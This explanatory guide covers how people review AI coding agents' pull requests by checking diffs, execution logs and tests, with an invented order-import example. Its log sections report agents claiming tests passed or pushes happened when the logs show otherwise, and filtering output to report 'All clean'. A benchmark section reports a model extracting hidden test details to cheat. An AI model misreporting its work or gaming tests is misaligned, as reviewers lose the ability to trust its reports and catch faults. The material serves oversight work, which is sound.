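Suppose that the central part of the invented diff looks like this, with a plus sign before each line the agent added:

```diff
+@retry_on_timeout(attempts=3)
 def import_record(record):
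+    if seen_in_last_hour(record.order_number):
+        return
     order_system.save(record)
```

The first added line makes the program try the whole function up to three times if the company's order system doesn't reply in time. The other two keep these retries from creating duplicate orders. The system may have saved the record even though its reply was lost, so before saving, the program checks whether the system has received anything with the same order number in the last hour, and stops if it has.

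The duplicate check changes which records the program imports. That change was not on the list of expected edits, and the agent's summary, "retries added", doesn't mention it. A reviewer could reasonably approve of the check anyway, because programmers often combine one with retries. But it adds a condition that returns early, without saving the record, if the order number has appeared in the last hour, so the reviewer needs to know whether two different records can share a number.

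The reviewer has to search outside the diff for other uses of `order_number`. The search leads to the refund code, where a partial refund is a separate record with the original order's number. If a customer orders three items and gets a refund for one of them 20 minutes later, the new code recognizes the order number and returns without saving the refund. The old code would have tried to save it, so this is a regression.

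The reviewer can now send the change back and point to a specific fault. If every record has its own identifier, the agent could check that instead of the order number. A test could import an order followed within the hour by a partial refund.

### What reviewers raise on agents' pull requests

Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, collected 19,450 comments that reviewers left on specific lines of 3,177 agent pull requests. They derived 12 themes from the comments and used a language model to assign one theme to each comment. On a sample of 571 comments, the model's theme matched a human annotator's 78.63% of the time.

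The most common theme was the core implementation, including whether the logic was correct, with 38.5% of comments. Next were simplifying or removing redundant code (14%), documentation (11.4%), style (10.3%) and requests to undo or restore something (10%). The requests to undo are consistent with the evidence that agents make unnecessary edits. Testing made up just over 5% of comments, dependencies 3.3%, security 2.9%, and build settings and configuration 2.5%. Three smaller themes were performance, automated workflows and command-line tools.

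Few comments concern the files this procedure puts first, but those comments may matter more. Security was the main theme in 5.59% of rejected pull requests and 3.05% of accepted ones. Build settings and configuration were the main theme in 3.11% of rejected pull requests and 1.57% of accepted ones. Documentation was the main theme more often in accepted pull requests, perhaps because reviewers polish a change only when they expect to merge it. The differences are small, and Haider and Zimmermann did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

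The pull requests come from the same collection that Pham and Ghaleb used, which covers agents from 2025. The study has no human pull requests for comparison, so it can't show which of these concerns are specific to agents. The paper also doesn't describe excluding comments by automated reviewers. Most importantly, a fault like the dropped refund would appear in these counts only if a reviewer had noticed it and commented.

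### What reading the diff cannot settle

Some questions about a change depend on how the code runs, so a reviewer can't answer them by reading the diff. The order-import diff limits the program to three attempts, but whether three are enough depends on how long the remote server stays unresponsive. Reading also can't confirm that code is faster or that it works with the library version on the company's servers.

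The size of a diff also limits how thoroughly a reviewer can check it. Goel and colleagues examined patches that averaged 4.5 separate blocks of changes for shorter tasks and about 28 for longer ones, including tests and documentation. A reviewer can follow every condition and caller through four or five blocks, but probably not through 28, especially if the blocks affect one another.

When a diff is too large to follow, the reviewer can ask for it in parts. Practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) named bounded scope as one of the conditions for spending effort on an agent's pull request. Keleher keeps each diff small by merging changes often and leaving unfinished features switched off.

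Asking the agent to trim its own diff helps less. When Goel and colleagues had agents audit their patches for unneeded code, the agents found only 35.5% of it, and about a third of the code they flagged was necessary. The reviewer would have to read the trimmed version as carefully as the original.

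## What does the execution log show that the summary and the diff do not?

A diff shows the code an agent left behind but not the commands it ran, and the summary mentions few of them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared closing reports with logs in 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat, the collection that Yang and colleagues also used. The median session had 59 actions, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a complete report would be as long as the log, but a reviewer has to open the log to learn about the other actions.

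Some of those actions leave no trace in the diff. Baumann and colleagues report that more than 45% of agents' tool calls in SWE-chat are shell commands (instructions to the operating system), mostly for handling files and version control. A shell command can delete a folder outside the project or overwrite a branch on the server without changing the diff. Of the 355,942 actions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich collected, 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for such irreversible commands. Many were probably harmless, such as deleting temporary files, but a reviewer can search a log for such commands in seconds.

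### What a log records

A full log contains the following for each command.

| Part of the record | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Command and its arguments (the options and file names that follow it) | Which check the agent ran, and on which files or tests |
| Working directory | Which copy of the project the command ran in |
| Code version | Whether the check covered the code now up for review |
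| Output | What the check found |
| Exit code, a number the program returns when it ends | Whether the program reported success (usually 0) or an error |
| Position in the order of events | Whether the check came before or after the last edit |

Some tools don't store the directory or the code version with each command. The reviewer can usually work them out from the last command that changed directory and the edits and commits that came before the check.

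A failed test run can still end with an exit code of 0, which normally signals success. Agents often send a program's output through a second program that shortens it, and in most shells the exit code then comes from the second program by default. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, write that an exit status is informative only if it faithfully reflects what the tests were meant to check. They recommend keeping every test's name and result, along with the diagnostic output, so that people can tell skipped tests from passed ones.

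### Checking a claim against the log

The reviewer first turns each important claim into a question. "All tests pass" becomes "which command ran the tests, and what did it report about the code in this pull request?" The next step is to find the command that could answer the question and check five things:

1. The command ran.
2. It ran on the final version of the code.
3. It acted on the right object, such as the right branch or server.
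4. Its output is complete.
5. It tests what the agent claims.

Each check corresponds to a documented failure, though nobody has measured whether reviewers who follow this list make better decisions.

The execution log shows whether the agent ran the commands needed to do what it reported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported "All tests pass" when its only commands were text searches through the test files. Another agent reported pushing its changes to the server, but the log contained only commands that display the state of the code. In such cases, the reviewer can search the log for the name of the test runner or for the push command.

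Reviewers can also use an agent's plan to find commands missing from the log. In sessions where agents stated a plan, they skipped an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its closing report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work (a rank correlation of 0.55). This comparison used only six broad types of action, so it doesn't show that those reports were false, but it gives reviewers a reason to check that each planned test has a matching command.

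**The log shows whether a check ran on the final version of the code.** The quickest way to tell is to find the last edit, working back from the end of the log, and count only the checks that follow it. For software already in use, the relevant version is the one running on the server. In case r4587 from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but the output listed an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

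**The log shows whether the agent acted on the right object.** In case r6748, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed its work to the wrong branch. When the user objected, the agent tried the expected branch name, and the pull request still didn't change. The agent discovered only then that it was pushing to the project's main repository instead of the contributor's copy. A reviewer could have compared the push destination with the branch named on the pull request. The tests didn't help because they don't check where the code is pushed.

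The execution log shows whether an agent filtered a command's output before reading it. In case r6827, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and bad formatting, and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". That left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and the agent reported "All clean". But "No fixes applied" means only that Biome changed nothing, and Biome can print that line alongside error messages. A later run found a formatting error. The filter is part of the command, so a reviewer can spot it in the log by looking for programs such as `grep`, `head` and `tail`, which keep only some of the lines.

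**The log shows whether a test supports the agent's claim.** In case r5260, a user's plugin for the coding agent OpenCode hung on startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and started it outside OpenCode with a mock client. Startup took 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin "should start normally". The user tried again immediately, and it still hung. The test had succeeded on the rebuilt plugin, but it had not used any of OpenCode's real services. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the conditions of the test with those in the claim. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the 19-millisecond result with the mock client and added that startup in OpenCode still had to be checked.

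### The log of the order import

Suppose the invented order-import log, with the file reading left out, looks like this.

| Step | Action | Output | Exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit `import_record`: add the retry | | |
| 2 | Run the whole test suite | 412 passed | 0 |
| 3 | Edit `import_record`: add the duplicate check | | |
| 4 | Run the tests in one file, `test_retry` | 37 passed | 0 |
| 5 | Replay 10,000 recorded orders on the old and new code | 200 failed (old), 160 failed (new) | 0 |
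| 6 | Commit and open the pull request | | |

The agent reported that "all 412 tests pass". They did pass in step 2, but the agent then changed the code. Only 37 tests ran on the version in the pull request, and the other 375 have never run with the duplicate check in place. If any of them covers refunds, it could now fail undetected.

The diff shows both edits together, and neither it nor the summary shows that one came before the full test run and the other after it. The agent may not have meant to mislead anyone, since rerunning only the most relevant tests after a small edit is a common way to save time. But the duplicate check is the edit that drops partial refunds, and the agent reran only the tests for retries.

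The replay in step 5 ran after the last edit, so the two percentages come from the code under review. Its output contains only the totals, so the log confirms that 160 orders failed but not which ones.

The reviewer doesn't need to argue with the agent about the tests. Running all 412 on the final commit answers the question directly.

### When reading logs changed a score

Researchers who evaluate agents have also found that results can change when someone examines how they were produced. Their evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, but test results reported in a pull request can go wrong in the same ways.

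The program that reads the test output, called a parser, can introduce errors. SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in Python projects, uses a parser to extract each test's name and result from a log. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that this parser failed when a test's entry ran over several lines. In one Django task, it recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Errors like this affected the lists of required tests in 54.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 54.7% in SWE-bench Lite, two subsets of the benchmark.

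After repairing the parser and the lists, Yu and colleagues found that 79 patches on Verified and 64 on Lite had counted as passing when they should have failed. The two selections share some tasks, so these numbers should not be added together. The agents come from the December 2024 leaderboards, but their age hardly matters because the fault was in the evaluation software. Finding these errors required no new tests, because the existing tests had already produced the evidence and it had been parsed incorrectly.

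An agent can also earn its score by finding a way around a task instead of solving it. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

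| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably, and excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. But the estimates all come from the same runs, and someone who saw only which submissions passed would have arrived at the highest one, because a pass obtained by cheating looks like any other pass.

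Reading logs can also show that a score is too low. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether agents can handle airline customer service requests. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks, including cases where the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Across 13 models, the average rate of succeeding five times out of five was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the sound ones, which implies that the agents almost never passed the flawed tasks all five times. The researchers started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, which favours finding errors that lower scores, but they also checked each task by hand.

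In a code review, a test can likewise fail because the agent's environment lacked a tool or a password, and the log usually shows that error. A reviewer who sees only the failure might send back a change that works.

### Having a program read the log

The median log, at 59 actions, is short enough to read, but some are far longer. Kirgis and colleagues mention logs of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and acknowledge the objection that even having an AI model read these repeatedly can cost too much. They reply that searching a log for a specific behaviour takes far fewer passes than doing the original work and is easier for a model.

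Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It takes an agent's report and the log that precedes it, picks out the checkable claims, and labels each as faithful or unfaithful, citing its evidence. It looks for the team's four categories of error. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims that people had already labelled.

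| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Recall: share of unfaithful claims it flagged | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision: share of flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 of 484 | 195 of 484 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 42 of 1,872 | 78 of 1,872 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The counts in the last two rows follow from the published percentages.

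FaithDetector's 63 misses are more dangerous than its 42 false alarms, because nothing prompts the reviewer to look at a claim the detector has passed. It missed about one unfaithful claim for every six or seven reports. About one in 30 of the claims it did not flag was unfaithful, compared with roughly one in five of all the claims. That is a large improvement, but not good enough for claims that decide whether code gets deployed, so the reviewer should check those by hand even when the detector does not flag them.

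A false alarm mostly wastes the time a reviewer spends checking the evidence. In report n120, an agent said that `npm install`, which installs a project's packages, had generated `package-lock.json`. The file did not exist beforehand, the installation succeeded, and the command normally creates this file. FaithDetector flagged the claim anyway because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file was there. About one alarm in 11 was false, so a reviewer should not reject a change because of an alarm alone.

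In report n444, by contrast, FaithDetector caught an error that the plain prompt missed. The agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button.

These results may somewhat overstate the detector's performance because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, their labels and their matching of alarms to claims may share errors with the detector. All the sessions came from public projects, so its accuracy on private company code is unknown.

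An automatic checker can be much worse than this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, to judge claims that simple matching rules could not settle. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand and found 63 unsupported by the log. The model had accepted 37 of those 63 but rejected only seven of the 36 supported claims, so its errors mostly favoured the agent. The claims and the task differed from those in the FaithDetector test, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the model. Kirgis and colleagues advise checking any such tool against human labels, on logs not used to develop it. A team could do this with a few dozen of its own past reports before relying on a checker.

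### What a log cannot establish

A log may be incomplete. Some tools cut long output, which can remove a failure in the middle of a test run. Agents also hand parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. Baumann and colleagues found this in 48% of Claude Code sessions, and the recording tool they used captures a subagent's transcript only where the agent supports it. Where it doesn't, the main log may contain only the subagent's report, which needs checking like any other summary.

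A log contains only what the agent ran. If the agent never tested a refund within an hour of an order, the log can't show what would happen. The code may still handle that case correctly, and the tests that did run may be too weak to reveal a fault.

The agent's working environment may differ from the one where the code will run. It can contain files the agent never committed, packages left over from earlier attempts, or changed settings, any of which could make a test pass. Wu and colleagues describe an extreme case from early research on automatic program repair. The software being repaired was the PHP interpreter, and the experimenters' setup used the repaired interpreter to help determine whether its own tests passed. When other researchers reran archived patches, some did not produce the intended test results.

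A rerun in a clean environment is therefore stronger evidence than a log of the agent's own run. It starts from the committed code and installs only the packages the project declares, as continuous integration typically does. The reviewer then knows which version the tests covered and that the agent did not filter the output. For the order import, the rerun would take one command.

A rerun only repeats the tests, so it would not have exposed the problem with the mock client in case r5260. It also cannot show whether the agent deleted something outside the project, so the reviewer still needs the log for that. The reviewer can check a claim about the present state of something by looking at it directly. The user in case r6748 opened the pull request and saw that the work was not done.

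## What do passing tests leave unproved?

Suppose the reviewer of the hypothetical order import reruns the whole suite on the final commit in a clean environment, and all 412 tests pass. This confirms that the agent's claim holds for the code in the pull request. But the new code still drops partial refunds, and the bug goes undetected because no test imports an order and then a refund for it within the hour.

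Passing tests show only that the code met the written assertions on the chosen inputs. Wu and colleagues explain that judging whether the change is correct also depends on which behaviours the tests cover and whether their expected results are right.

Some tests check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) classified 86,156 changes agents made to test files, and 80.2% contained only weak checks on the result or no explicit check. A test with no explicit check passes whenever the code runs without an error. The figure may overstate the problem, since an edit to a test file can legitimately change only a helper or some sample data.

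### Coverage and mutation score

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that run during the tests. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because tests can't check a line they never run, but a line that does run can still do the wrong thing without making a test fail.

Another invented function decides whether a program may retry a failed step. It allows a retry only while the program has made fewer than three attempts and less than 60 seconds have passed.

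```python
def may_retry(attempts, seconds):
    if attempts < 3 or seconds < 60:
        return True
    else:
        return False
```

Two tests cover the retry function. One checks that it returns `True` after one attempt and 10 seconds, and the other checks that it returns `False` after three attempts and 90 seconds. Both pass, with 100% line coverage. But the function uses `or` where it should use `and`, so after three attempts in 10 seconds it returns `True` and the program tries a fourth time.

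Mutation testing can expose this. A tool or a person makes one small deliberate change to the code at a time and reruns the tests after each change. Each changed version is called a mutant, and the tests catch it if at least one fails. The mutation score is the number of mutants caught divided by the number made.

| Deliberate change | Result for 1 attempt, 10 seconds (expected `True`) | Result for 3 attempts, 90 seconds (expected `False`) | Caught? |
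|---|---|---|---|
| `or` becomes `and` | `True` | `False` | No |
| `attempts < 3` becomes `attempts <= 3` | `True` | `True` | Yes |
| `return True` becomes `return False` | `False` | `False` | Yes |
| `return False` becomes `return True` | `True` | `True` | Yes |

The mutation score is three out of four, or 75%. The surviving mutant shows that the tests pass with either `or` or `and`, and here the mutant is the correct function. A reviewer can confirm this by checking the rule and adding a third test. Three attempts after 10 seconds should return `False`, but the function as written fails that test.

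A high mutation score doesn't prove that the code is right either. If the agent had written the third test by copying what the function currently returns, the tests would catch all four mutants and the fault would remain. A score below 100% doesn't always mean the tests have a gap, because some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could catch them.

Mutation score has better support than coverage as a measure of a test suite. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which high coverage did not imply that tests were good at finding faults, while catching mutants (small, deliberate changes to the code) correlated with catching real faults. However, the usual mutants do not represent some kinds of real fault.

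### Fixes that pass and behave differently

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines how often a change passes its tests but is still wrong. It studies 877 patches that three tools produced for SWE-bench Verified, all of which passed the benchmark's tests.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they made their own fix. Wang and colleagues first ran every test file, and 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed. One of these changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data in an old format, and the existing decoding function could no longer read the result. The test that caught this was in a file the benchmark had not run. The agent in the order import likewise ran only 37 of the 412 tests after its last edit.

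Then they used differential tests to look for differences that the developers' tests would miss. A differential test runs two versions of the code on the same input and compares their behavior. In their tool, PatchDiff, one version of the project has the generated patch and the other has the developers' own fix. PatchDiff picks functions that contain or call the changed code, and has a language model write tests that should pass on one version and fail on the other. Because some tests give varying results on unchanged code, PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on each version. It keeps a test only if it passes all 20 times on one version and fails at least once on the other.

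PatchDiff flagged 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed every developer test. On a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff found differences in 56, while CoverUp, a tool that writes tests to increase coverage, found none. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CoverUp because it had trouble setting up the projects and produced tests for only 40 of the patches.

One flagged patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point on a plane raised the error for imaginary coordinates, which are not allowed. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The tool's patch instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so the error went away and the tests passed. PatchDiff's test created a point with an imaginary coordinate, and the patched program accepted it.

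That patch was clearly wrong, but a difference in behaviour does not by itself prove an error. Wang and colleagues judged 77 of the flagged patches by hand and found 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. In two of the four correct cases, the test used an input for which the program has no defined behaviour. In the other two, the difference came from a change the developers had made that was unrelated to the issue.

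The uncertain cases arise mostly from problems with the task. In one, the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures to a file. The tool's patch fixed this by discarding a figure's link to its drawing surface, so a reloaded figure no longer had one, whereas the developers' fix kept the drawing surface available after reloading. Nobody can tell from the issue whether the tool's version is acceptable, because the expected behavior isn't described there. A maintainer who knew how people use the library might have been able to decide quickly.

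If the 77 patches are typical of those flagged, about 11% of all 877 were certainly incorrect, including 23 that failed the developers' tests but were not flagged by PatchDiff. If every uncertain patch were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. The true share is probably between the two, though PatchDiff may also have missed faults. The tools date from early 2025 or before, so neither number is a good estimate for current agents.

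The kind of difference may be more useful to a reviewer than the rate. In 27.3% of the 77 patches, the difference came from an extra change the developers had not made, and in only 5.2% from a missing change. Extra changes also accounted for eight of the 22 incorrect patches. The duplicate check in the order import is an extra change of this kind.

### Whether maintainers would merge code that passes

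Reviewers are responsible for more than how code behaves, so they may reject code that works. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), METR measured how often this happens. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI agents and decided whether they would merge each one. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written the code. They knew that it had passed automated tests, and METR asked them to overlook any lack of new tests.

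Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only about 68% of these. METR divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68 to adjust for this, so an agent with a raw merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's automated scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. The published figures imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the agent patches that had passed the tests.

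The direction of this result is solid, but its size is less certain. The adjustment is based on 47 patches, and METR's confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty this adds. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so we can't tell how much of their gaps came from the project and how much from one person's standards.

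METR had the maintainers give a main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, breaking other code, or failing to solve the problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that passed but had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on it than the Claude models. Maintainers also found patches that passed the tests without resolving the issue.

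The study measured the agents' first drafts, because they had no chance to revise their code after feedback the way a human contributor normally would. METR therefore doesn't claim that the gap reflects a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and expects that better prompting would remove many of the quality problems.

The models are also old by now, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on about two thirds of these tasks. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, reports that Claude Opus 5 solves 97% to 98% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that would take a person up to an hour. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a commentary on METR's data, notes that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Sonnet 4.5.

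*SWE-Gate* (September 2026) examines a related question without repeating METR's study. It turned constraints from real code reviews into tests, separate from the tests of whether a repair works. Of 644 repairs that worked, 221 (34%) violated the constraints provided with the task. This is evidence that the gap persists in agents newer than METR's, and it doesn't depend on how strict a particular maintainer is.

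A much lower figure comes from a benchmark for which maintainers wrote the merge criteria, built by Cognition, the company behind the agent Devin. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. The score doesn't separate broken code from working code that a maintainer would reject.

### Tests that reject correct code

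Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or task description for 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation. One task for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was to add type information to diagrams. Its tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, that the task didn't mention, so a working solution that used another name failed before any test of its behaviour could run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't part of the task. One SymPy task described a single problem, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed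 three.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests would be more common among those. It represents 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. In a smaller check, METR had maintainers review patches the benchmark had rejected, and found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. Those patches were not a random sample either. They came from a range of models that probably failed many tasks simply because their code was wrong.

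A model can also pass an unfair test because it has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task did not explicitly call for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the later version of Django that introduced it.

OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later in 2026 withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. This was the problem chosen most often for 9.4% of the benchmark in the engineers' review and 4.1% in the agent-assisted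 review.

OpenAI's own models are scored on these benchmarks, so OpenAI benefits when people attribute failures to the tests. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the full set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because the task was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but OpenAI also counted tests that were too lenient.

In an ordinary pull request, the agent can usually read the project's tests, so it is less likely to fail because a test expects a name it could not have known. The greater risk is probably that it will change correct code to satisfy an assertion that nobody needs. When a test fails, or when an agent says it changed the code to make a test pass, the reviewer should check whether the assertion tests a requirement or an incidental detail of the old code.

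### Can agents write tests that tell right from wrong?

The agent that wrote the code in a pull request often wrote the tests too. Lu and colleagues measured how well agents write tests, using 619 tasks in ten programming languages and 82,579 candidate patches, 27,749 of them correct. Each agent wrote tests for the reported problem, and the researchers ran them on the faulty program, the developers' fix and every candidate patch for that task.

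| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix | 59.29% | 65.11% | 68.17% |
| Incorrect patches rejected | 88.57% | 83.74% | 85.91% |
| Correct patches accepted | 50.20% | 62.19% | 66.76% |
| Tasks where the tests got all of these right | 9.21% | 7.92% | 7.11% |

The 9.21% in the last row was the best result of any agent, but the measure is strict. Tasks had about 133 candidate patches on average, and a single wrong verdict counted as failure. If a set of tests judged each patch correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 133 right only about 7% of the time.

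A reviewer usually has one patch to judge, so the middle rows are more relevant. If half of the patches a reviewer receives are correct and GPT-5.6 Sol's average rates apply, at least 81% of the patches that passed its tests would be correct, but so would up to 36% of those that failed. A pass is therefore fairly good evidence that a patch is correct, while a failure is only weak evidence that it is incorrect. An agent's errors can be more evenly balanced. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 76.47% of correct patches but rejected only 74.12% of incorrect ones.

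This calculation probably overstates the evidence that passing tests provide in a real pull request. The candidate patches came from many different models, whereas in a pull request one agent may have based both the code and the tests on the same misreading. For example, an agent that writes code as if each order number identifies a single record will not write a test for a refund that reuses an order number.

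Other features of the study make agents look worse than they may be. The researchers removed tasks that most agents found easy. They also removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or too narrow, then labelled a patch correct if it passed the official tests. Even so, some disagreements between agents' tests and the official tests remained. In a task for the web server Caddy, one agent's tests ignored the order of a list of addresses, but the official tests checked it. The agent's tests also required an error when a certain setting was empty, but the official tests did not. The task specified neither behaviour, so it's hard to call either choice a mistake.

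### Checking the tests in a pull request

To confirm that a new test fails on the old code, the reviewer keeps the new test files, restores the previous version of the program, and runs the tests. The failure should come from the assertion about the bug. If the test fails only because it calls a function that the old code lacks, the failure does not show that the test checks what the function does.

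In most of the merged performance fixes that *Merged, Not Measured* examined, the added tests also passed on the unfixed code. This is partly expected, because slow code usually returns the right answer, so only a speed test would fail. Failing on the old code is also only a minimum requirement for a test. The agents that Lu and colleagues tested often wrote tests that met this requirement but still accepted incorrect patches.

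The next check is to break the new code on purpose, which is mutation testing by hand. In the invented order import, the reviewer deletes the duplicate check and reruns the suite, and all 412 tests still pass. No test depends on the duplicate check, so the suite provides no evidence that the check does what the agent intended. The reviewer restores it and lowers the number of attempts from three to two. The tests pass again because the mock server always replies on the second attempt. Each experiment takes one run of the suite, so it makes sense to reserve them for conditions, limits and early returns, where a mistake would do the most harm.

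Neither check helps with an input that nobody thought of. To look for such cases, the reviewer can run the old and new versions on recorded inputs and compare the results record by record. The agent's replay ran both versions but reported only totals, so the reviewer can't tell whether some imports that used to work now fail. A list of every record with a different outcome would show this. The comparison should include what each version saved in the order system, because the duplicate check skips a record without raising an error.

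To make the two runs comparable, both versions should write to a test copy of the order system and run with the same recorded delays. Running the old version twice shows which differences arise by chance. Someone then has to judge the remaining differences, as Wang and colleagues did with their 77 patches. For example, the change is meant to let orders arrive that used to time out, but a refund that no longer arrives is a regression.

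PatchDiff compared each patch with a fix that developers had already accepted. A reviewer normally has only the old code, which contains the bug, so agreement between the old and new versions shows that behaviour is unchanged, not that it is correct. The comparison also covers only recorded behaviour. If no customer in the 10,000 orders asked for a partial refund within the hour, the two versions will agree on every refund and the reviewer will miss the fault.

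## How can an average improve while a rare scenario gets worse, and how is that scenario found?

An average over many cases mostly reflects the common ones. If a change helps those a little, the average can improve even though a rare kind of case now fails far more often. This happens in the invented order import example.

### The replay, split by scenario

Suppose the reviewer repeats the agent's replay and keeps the result for every record instead of only the totals. An import counts as failed if the record is missing from the order system afterwards, so refunds that the duplicate check drops count as failures. Of the 10,000 recorded orders, 9,800 are ordinary and 200 are partial refunds.

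| Scenario | Records | Failed under the old code | Failed under the new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary orders | 9,800 | 196 (2.00%) | 100 (1.02%) |
| Partial refunds | 200 | 4 (2.00%) | 60 (30.00%) |
| All | 10,000 | 200 (2.00%) | 160 (1.60%) |

The overall failure rate is a weighted average, in which each scenario counts in proportion to its share of the cases:

overall failure rate = sum over all scenarios of (share of cases × failure rate in that scenario)

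The new code's overall failure rate is 0.98 × 1.02% + 0.02 × 30%, or 1.6%, so the agent's figure was correct. But partial refunds now fail 15 times as often as before. They make up 2% of the records and 38% of the remaining failures.

The 30% failure rate is also an average. Suppose 58 of the 200 partial refunds came within an hour of the order, and the new code drops all 58. Among the other 142, failures fell from four to two because the retries help there as well. So only partial refunds made within an hour of the order got worse, and their failure rate rose from 0% to 100%.

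### How far a rare scenario can fall before the average shows it

Let *w* be the rare scenario's share of all cases, and suppose the failure rate in the other cases falls by *d*. That lowers the overall rate by (1 − *w*) × *d*. If the rare scenario's failure rate rises by *r*, that raises the overall rate by *w* × *r*. The average gets no worse as long as

*r* ≤ *d* × (1 − *w*) / *w*

With *w* at 0.02, the multiplier (1 − *w*) / *w* is 49. The failure rate for ordinary orders fell by 0.98 percentage points, so the refund failure rate could have risen by 48 points, from 2% to 50%, before the overall rate returned to 2.0%. If the agent had fixed every ordinary order, all 200 refunds could have failed and the overall rate would still have been 2.0%.

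The multiplier is 9 for a scenario that makes up a tenth of cases and 999 for one that makes up a thousandth. A very rare scenario barely changes the average even when nothing else improves. If it makes up less than one case in 2,000, it can fail completely and add less than 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which may not change a figure given to one decimal place.

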